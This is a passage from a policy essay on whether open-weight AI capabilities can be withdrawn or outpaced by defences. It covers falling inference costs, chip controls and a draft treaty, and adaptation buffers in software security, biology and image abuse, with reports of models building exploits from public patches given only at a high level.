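after three years. Better software will help too. One user's post on Hugging Face reports that vLLM's developers increased K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second for each user by adding a small model that guesses the next few tokens for K3 to check. But K3 itself is likely to get several times cheaper, while K3's level of ability gets perhaps a hundred times cheaper.

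### What one gaming card can do

In August 2025 Epoch AI looked at the models that fit on a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card that then cost under $2,500. The best of them matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters, released in July 2025, scored 53 on one general index, while OpenAI's o1, the best model when it came out in December 2024, scored 52.

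Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its own data provide weak evidence of this, since the same Qwen3 model still ranked slightly below o1 when people compared answers without knowing which model had written them.

The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so K3's files would fill 49 of them. To run K3-level AI on one card, somebody has to train a model that is as good as K3 but about a fiftieth of its size or less. Closed models first reached K3's level in about April 2026, judging by the 95-day lag when K3 came out. If Epoch AI's finding still holds, a model running on a gaming card should be able to match K3 on benchmarks by the spring of 2027. If the true lag between closed models and gaming cards is twice as long, that would happen by the spring of 2028.

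The wait will probably be longer for programming jobs that take hours, which K3 is especially good at, because small errors add up over long tasks.

### What K3's level of ability might cost in 2029

When K3 came out, it cost $0.95 per task to run on a well-known index of useful work, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. If the price of that level of ability falls by a factor f each year, the cost after three years will be

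$0.95 ÷ f³

| Yearly fall in price | Total fall after three years | Cost per task in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (weakest models) | 5-fold | 19 cents |
| 5-fold | 125-fold | 0.8 cents |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 0.1 cents |
| 31-fold (strongest models) | 30,000-fold | 0.003 cents |

No single row is likely to be right for all three years. K3 started near the top in ability, where prices fall fastest, but by 2029 its ability will be ordinary, and prices for ordinary models fall slowly. If the price fell tenfold in the first year, fivefold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third, it would fall 85-fold in total, to about a cent per task.

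Shortages could slow this down. From late 2025, ordinary computer memory became much more expensive as manufacturers switched production to the type that AI chips use. This particularly affects large models, since people can't run K3 at home mostly because they lack the memory. Rents can also rise above costs when chips are scarce. Runpod charges about $9 an hour for each B300, while SemiAnalysis estimates the cost to a large cloud company that owns its chips at $2.26. Some of the difference pays for idle machines and support, but the gap suggests that prices needn't follow costs closely.

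However, a shortage would have to be severe to make much difference. Suppose that hardware prices double by 2029 instead of falling by a little over half, as the 30% trend predicts. A K3-level task would then cost about 4.4 times as much as projected. If the price is otherwise falling fivefold a year, that sets people back by

log(4.4) ÷ log(5) ≈ 0.9 years

or about eleven months. In the example above, the cost per task would be around 5 cents instead of 1.

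More importantly, the data may not apply to models like K3. The data end in October 2025, and K3 scores 93.5% on the science benchmark that gave the clearest results. Because that leaves almost no room for higher scores, a cheap model could equal K3 on the benchmark and still be worse at most things. The trend could also speed up if AI systems do more of the work of making models efficient.

### Whether controlling chips could bring a capability back

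*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments may find chips easier to control than data or algorithms. Officials can find large numbers of chips, count them and keep them from particular users, none of which is easy with ideas or files. A few companies also dominate the supply. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's AI chips.

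Dependence on scarce compute gives critics of the foreclosure claim their best argument that diffusion is reversible. If the governments of a few countries stopped the production of advanced chips, existing chips would gradually wear out, and the weights of large models would become useless without hardware to run them.

How long this would take depends on how long chips last. Some of the best public evidence comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report on training a model with 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times, and faults in the chips' memory did so 72 times. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would have been

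(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

At that rate half the chips would be gone in about seven years, and 15% would still be working after twenty. The real loss was probably lower, because technicians can fix some faults by restarting or repairing a machine, and Meta was running its chips almost constantly. But the H100s were fairly new, and older chips may fail more often.

Companies usually stop using chips long before they fail. In 2025 Amazon began writing off some of its servers over five years instead of six, and gave the pace of progress in AI as a reason. The shorter period reflects when newer chips are expected to make the old ones uneconomic, rather than when the old ones will break. During a ban on new chips, owners would have good reason to look after the ones they had. A group that needed only eight working B300s could buy a few spares and run K3 for decades.

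AI hardware is also harder to detect in small quantities. The largest data centres use around a gigawatt of electricity, and satellites can photograph them under construction. Exxact's server uses up to 15.5 kilowatts, about 1/65,000 as much. That is roughly the power used by a dozen American homes, and the server also needs a good deal of cooling, so it would be conspicuous in a flat but not in a small factory.

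### The draft treaty

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that sets out in detail how chips could be controlled internationally. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how they were being used. The coalition would also track the production of new chips.

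The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people, and it would let people go on using current models, but its rules would also give governments considerable power over those models. Scan lists the eight-B300 server at 72 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) in eight-bit arithmetic. An H100 is rated at about 4 by the same measure, so the server counts as roughly 18 H100s, just above the treaty's limit. Hyperstack's 32 H100s are well above it. Nearly everyone running K3 in full would therefore have to do so in an inspected building, and governments could decide together to stop them. Such a ban would be an exception to the idea that diffusion cannot be reversed, although the model file would still exist.

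The Mac Studio that runs the hobbyist's version of K3 is far below the limit. So is a gaming card.

Scher and colleagues recognise that better algorithms would undermine their limits on training, so their draft treaty also bans some research into more efficient AI. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, since a researcher can work on an algorithm with a notebook and a few chips. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they admit the political will doesn't exist.

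### Delay

Sastry and colleagues support controls on compute but don't expect them to keep a capability from people permanently. Because of the access effect, restrictions mostly delay a capability's spread. If governments limited training to a tenth of the compute that some capability requires today, the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier imply that people could reach it within that limit in about two years or less. A government could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would affect more businesses and universities that have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

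A ban on efficiency research would lengthen the delay, but it would have to work almost everywhere, because one published method is enough. It also couldn't remove methods that people already know.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small amounts of compute alone, partly to protect people's privacy. This is sensible for frontier policies, but policies on fixed capabilities would miss more of them every year, because old capabilities eventually run on small computers.

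The other difficulty is chips that have already been sold. When the draft treaty took effect, governments would have to find millions of AI chips and persuade or force their owners to move them. Experience with export controls is discouraging. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could run K3 in more than 4,000 places at once. Chinese companies also make AI chips, though fewer, and vLLM's instructions for K3 link to a version for Huawei's chips.

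The main advantage of a treaty over export controls would be China's help in enforcing it. Inspectors might then find most of the large data centres quickly and most of the single servers eventually. Gaming cards would be much harder to find, because shops have sold them for years without recording who bought them. If a gaming card can run a model as good as K3 by 2028, a government that wanted to withdraw that level of ability would have to search the homes of people who play computer games. The inspectors in Toner's imaginary world face much the same problem and end up watching everybody with a large plot of land.

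## Studies of defences: whether protection overtakes old capabilities

Even if governments can't take an AI capability away from people, they may be able to make it useless, just as better locks make old lock picks worthless without anyone confiscating them. This section examines whether better defences will, in time, make a fixed AI capability harmless. If so, step 3 of the foreclosure argument fails even where steps 1 and 2 hold.

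### The adaptation buffer

Toner describes the adaptation buffer as a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. The buffer begins when somebody can clearly foresee a capability and ends when the capability becomes widely available, so governments can lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner or delaying its spread. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to.

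Whether a buffer is long enough is a matter of subtraction:

time exposed = time to build the defence + time to get it to the people who need it − length of the buffer

If the answer is zero or less, the defence arrives first. The lags measured earlier, from three to ten months, roughly indicate how long the buffer is when nobody has foreseen the capability. The time a defence takes to reach people is easy to forget. A software company might repair a flaw in a day, but a hospital might take another year to install the repair.

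*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by the point at which they interrupt a harm. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal its designs and sell them to a foreign government. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend against the rest by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few employees open the most sensitive files. It can also plan a remedy, such as keeping false documents on its servers so that a buyer can't trust what the thief is selling.

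A simple way to see how these measures combine is

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × damage if it does

If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of these terms, the expected harm falls by seven eighths, even though the criminal's model is as capable as before. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. They also cite British roads, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths without getting rid of cars.

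### Old flaws that still work

Software is the best place to test the claim, because people have recorded attacks and repairs for decades. Attackers look for vulnerabilities, flaws that let them do something the software's makers didn't intend, and write programs called exploits to take advantage of them. The makers respond with a patch, which removes the flaw from any computer whose owner installs it.

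In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread around the world, locking the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanding payment to unlock them. It used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that hackers had published in April. Microsoft had already released a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it by May, including parts of England's health service, which had to cancel thousands of appointments.

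Some flaws stay useful to attackers for much longer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It listed more than 1,500 in February 2026, and attackers had used 65% of them in the previous year, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. On 20 May CISA (2026) added seven more after finding evidence that attackers were using them, and five of these dated from 2008 to 2010. Patch Day Alert's *CISA just gave the Conficker bug a 2026 deadline* identifies the oldest of the seven as the flaw behind Conficker, a worm that spread widely in 2008. SecurityWeek reports that the oldest entry in the whole catalogue is a 2002 flaw in versions of Windows that Microsoft abandoned long ago. The catalogue doesn't show how many computers still have each flaw, and for software that old there may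 be very few.

Organisations have also become slower at patching. CyberScoop reports that the telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they completely fixed only 26% of their catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to completely fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only nine days. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied Verizon with data on more than a billion individual repairs. The two medians are compatible if most machines are patched quickly but most organisations have a few that are patched late. An attacker may need only one unpatched server. In the Qualys data, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% showed no sign of being repaired.

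Abbasi blames the volume of work. The number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, while the speed of repair hardly changed. Qualys sells software for managing patches, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and some of the increase may come from a longer catalogue or more customers. But attackers do seem to be benefiting. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the most capable hacking models came out.

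These figures cover flaws that defenders already know about. The best-known estimate for secret flaws comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research institute RAND of more than 200 exploits for flaws with no public patch. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after somebody first found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. Ablon and Bogart call some flaws "immortal" because nobody maintains the software any more.

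Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and might be unusual. A bigger problem now is that the data end in 2016, when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person a lot of work. If AI models can find flaws in bulk, secret flaws in well-maintained software probably won't last nearly as long.

### Defenders who search first

Defenders had a chance in 2026 to test whether protection can overtake an AI capability. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that spring, it gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after the announcement, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was similarly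 good at building exploits.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai was worried too. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security companies access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The two-week delay was only about a tenth of the buffer.

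The Firefox web browser shows how much defenders can do in a few months. Mozilla, its maker, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to better techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

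Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." There is good reason for optimism because once a target installs the patch for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw against it.

But one clean-up isn't enough. In November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Either the earlier searches had missed them or Mozilla's programmers had added them since. Mozilla may still be ahead of anybody using an open-weight model, because OpenAI's result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could have found the same flaws.

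Mozilla has paid security staff and can send updates directly to its users, but a volunteer who maintains a small program alone may receive fifty bug reports and have time to fix only five. Each new patch also adds work for organisations that already can't keep up. If a hospital has a long list of uninstalled patches, 400 more won't make it safer unless it can install them.

### Attacks that arrive before the update

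A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Open-source programmers often publish a patch days or weeks before users receive it, and this delay is called the patch gap. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a patch to protect people who are slow to update, but the patched code is still visible.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used published Firefox fixes to produce working attacks on all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page, even if the visitor clicked on nothing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12.

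The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably pay much more for the first attack than for later ones. Still, only well-funded or unusually skilled attackers could have done this before. Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. The two tests differ too much to compare success rates, but the ability to turn patches into exploits spread from a restricted model to a downloadable one within months.

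GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, though Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 trying. This is some evidence that good defences can already defeat a capability that works elsewhere. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

Both browsers now release updates every week. If a repair becomes public just after one update and an attack takes 12 hours to build, users are exposed for about six and a half days until the next update. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch everywhere is exposed for another six weeks. Ament and colleagues recommend shipping repairs faster and keeping them secret until they are ready to ship.

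The US government is also requiring its agencies to fix flaws faster. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, federal agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. They had 180 days to adopt this schedule, so it should apply from early December. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* questions whether agencies with few security experts can manage this. However, at one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next routine update.

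The ability to attack through the patch gap will probably fade more slowly than the ability to discover flaws. GLM-5.3 may find no flaws by itself in the Firefox of 2029, after much better models have searched it. But if Mozilla publishes a repair that year, anyone can show it to GLM-5.3, and better models won't have made the repair harder to read. Faster updates and additional layers of security would protect users. GLM-5.3's attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. As hidden flaws like that become rarer, an old model should fail more often. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more overall.

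### Biology

Defences against disease take longer than software updates, because people have to test, manufacture and deliver them. In December 2020 Britain became the first Western country to authorise a Covid-19 vaccine, almost eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. That was years faster than usual, but it took most of another year for half the world's population to get a first dose. The development time alone was longer than any lag measured for open-weight models.

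But an adaptation buffer starts when people foresee the capability, whereas scientists can develop a specific vaccine only once they know which pathogen to expect. They already know this for smallpox, and the US government says it has enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country. Work on a vaccine against a newly designed virus would start only after the attack, so even a ten-year buffer wouldn't by itself produce one.

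A government can still use the buffer to prepare defences that work against many pathogens. Toner suggests broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, factories that can quickly scale up production, better disease monitoring, and stockpiles of protective equipment. A rich country could buy a large supply of masks in the few months a buffer might last, but would have to keep replacing them. The United States handed out most of its emergency stock of respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, didn't replace most of them, and was short of masks in 2020.

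Companies that make DNA can help prevent attacks by checking whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Many of the largest companies have screened orders this way voluntarily since 2009, so the method requires no new invention.

Making screening compulsory is slower. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 called for screening rules, and the resulting requirements for federally funded buyers were due to apply from April 2025, 18 months later. Open-weight models can catch up with the frontier several times in that period. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the requirements.

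Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more hopeful in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that somebody who has dangerous information still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and apply tacit know-how, and that governments can make each of these harder without restricting AI. The 2025 trial in which few beginners finished the laboratory tasks partly supports this, though newer models give better advice. These obstacles also protect against people who don't use AI.

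Attackers may nevertheless keep an advantage for a long time, because they need only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. A better AI model might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to give it to volunteers and wait to see whether it was safe. Some people would then refuse it. Because infections cross borders, a country with excellent defences could still suffer from an attack on a country without them.

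Better AI models also don't make people harder to infect. Masks and clean indoor air would reduce the danger, because they work against an airborne pathogen no matter who designed it. But installing good air filters in most schools, offices and hospitals would take many years, and governments would have to pay for them without knowing whether an attack would ever come.

The evidence is much weaker for biological defences than for software, because no equivalent of CISA's catalogue records which defences have stopped which attacks. Estimates have to rely on natural outbreaks, which involve no attacker choosing targets or deliberately adapting to defences.

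### Fake and abusive images

Defences can reduce the harm from fake and abusive images, but they don't change what the image generator can do. How much they help depends on whether the person making the fake wants to deceive people or humiliate someone.

A fake video of a politician taking a bribe does most of its damage when people believe it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest responding with software that detects AI-generated media, records of where a file came from, public awareness campaigns and, in extreme cases, rerunning an election. Old image models may become less useful for this kind of deception because the makers of detection software have had years to study their output, but detection doesn't help viewers who never see the results.

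If a teenager shares a fake nude picture of a classmate, others may pass it on even if they know it's fake, so proving that an AI model made it does little to help her. She needs people to stop sharing it. Websites can help by matching copies against the digital fingerprint of a reported image, but this works only after someone reports it, and the teenager can generate a new picture with a new fingerprint in seconds.

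The law can deter some people from trying and limit the damage when others do. The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule is too recent for good evidence about its effects, but it can't do much about a picture that classmates have already saved to their phones.

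Laws against child abuse imagery are much older and carry long prison sentences, yet the Internet Watch Foundation still found thousands of realistic AI videos of abuse in 2025. The laws may well have prevented many more, but people willing to risk prison have carried on. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to make such imagery. This is about as close as a law can come to withdrawing a released model. It would let police seize the copies they find, but copies are hard to find because an offender's computer looks like any other.

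These defences therefore reduce the number of victims and the harm to each without making the capability obsolete. If police stopped investigating or websites stopped removing images, a generator from 2022 would be as useful to offenders as before. A patched browser, by contrast, stays protected against the old exploit even if its maker goes out of business.

### Whether a few months is enough

Toner wrote about adaptation buffers partly in response to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. She would restrict access only temporarily, to allow time to prepare defences.

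Kapoor and Narayanan also prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that if restrictions provide only a few months' delay, governments should urgently prepare for the restrictions to fail. They also point out that restrictions fall on companies whose products have many good uses, rather than on the people who commit the crimes. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could make the restrictions ineffective, and the consequences would be worse if nobody had prepared.

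Kapoor and Narayanan cite software security as a precedent. Automated testing programs, which anyone can download, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these programs too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the programs to make them safer. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because those older programs typically found a flaw and left an expert to work out how to exploit it, while GLM-5.3 did both in Epoch AI's test. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk in this one.

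Others think a few months is far too short. A software developer who blogs as jyn praises Project Glasswing but argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run attacks "in a for loop", meaning that a computer repeats them with hardly any human involvement. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan are replying, thinks AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, which justifies extraordinary restrictions. If he is right about the surprises, buffers will often be shorter than Toner hopes, because nobody can prepare for a danger they haven't foreseen. Toner admits that several threats could arrive at once and that some buffers may be too short to prevent huge damage.

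Open-weight models catch up quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a reason not to rely on restrictions, but their opponents can take it as a reason to strengthen them. Which conclusion is better depends on what defenders would do with the extra time that stronger restrictions gave them. Another six months before GLM-5.3's release would have let Mozilla and other software companies find and fix more flaws, but it would have done little for a hospital with nobody to install the patches. For DNA screening, the American rules took 18 months to get from an order to a deadline, three times as long as that delay.

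The two sides are closer than they sound. Toner notices that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when she presses them, mainly want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help defenders prepare, if it is done well. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether governments should have the power to forbid the release of weights.

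Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies to cooperate for years, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with one order. The government cut off access to two Anthropic models almost immediately in June 2026, but it took a year and a half to prepare a DNA-screening requirement that the next president told officials to revise or replace within days. Resilience may well be the better policy, but governments might not carry it out before the buffer ends.

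### The three domains compared

The estimates in the table assume that defenders keep working and that the attacker's model stays as it is.

| Domain | Does a fixed capability lose its effect? | How fast? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Mostly, against targets that install updates quickly. Much less against neglected machines, or when attackers can use a published repair before users get it. | Months for well-maintained software, but a decade or more for some neglected machines | Fairly strong: patching records, CISA's catalogue, Firefox repairs and tests on two browsers |
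| Biology | Partly, if governments build defences that work against many pathogens. An attacker with a new pathogen may keep the advantage. | Years for screening and stockpiles, perhaps decades for clean indoor air | Weak: the Covid-19 vaccine, the history of screening rules and stockpiles, and trials with beginners |
| Fake and abusive images | Possibly, for fakes meant to deceive. Hardly at all for humiliating or abusive images, though law and removal reduce the harm. | No clear decline for abusive images | Moderate on continued misuse, weak on how much detection and law prevent |
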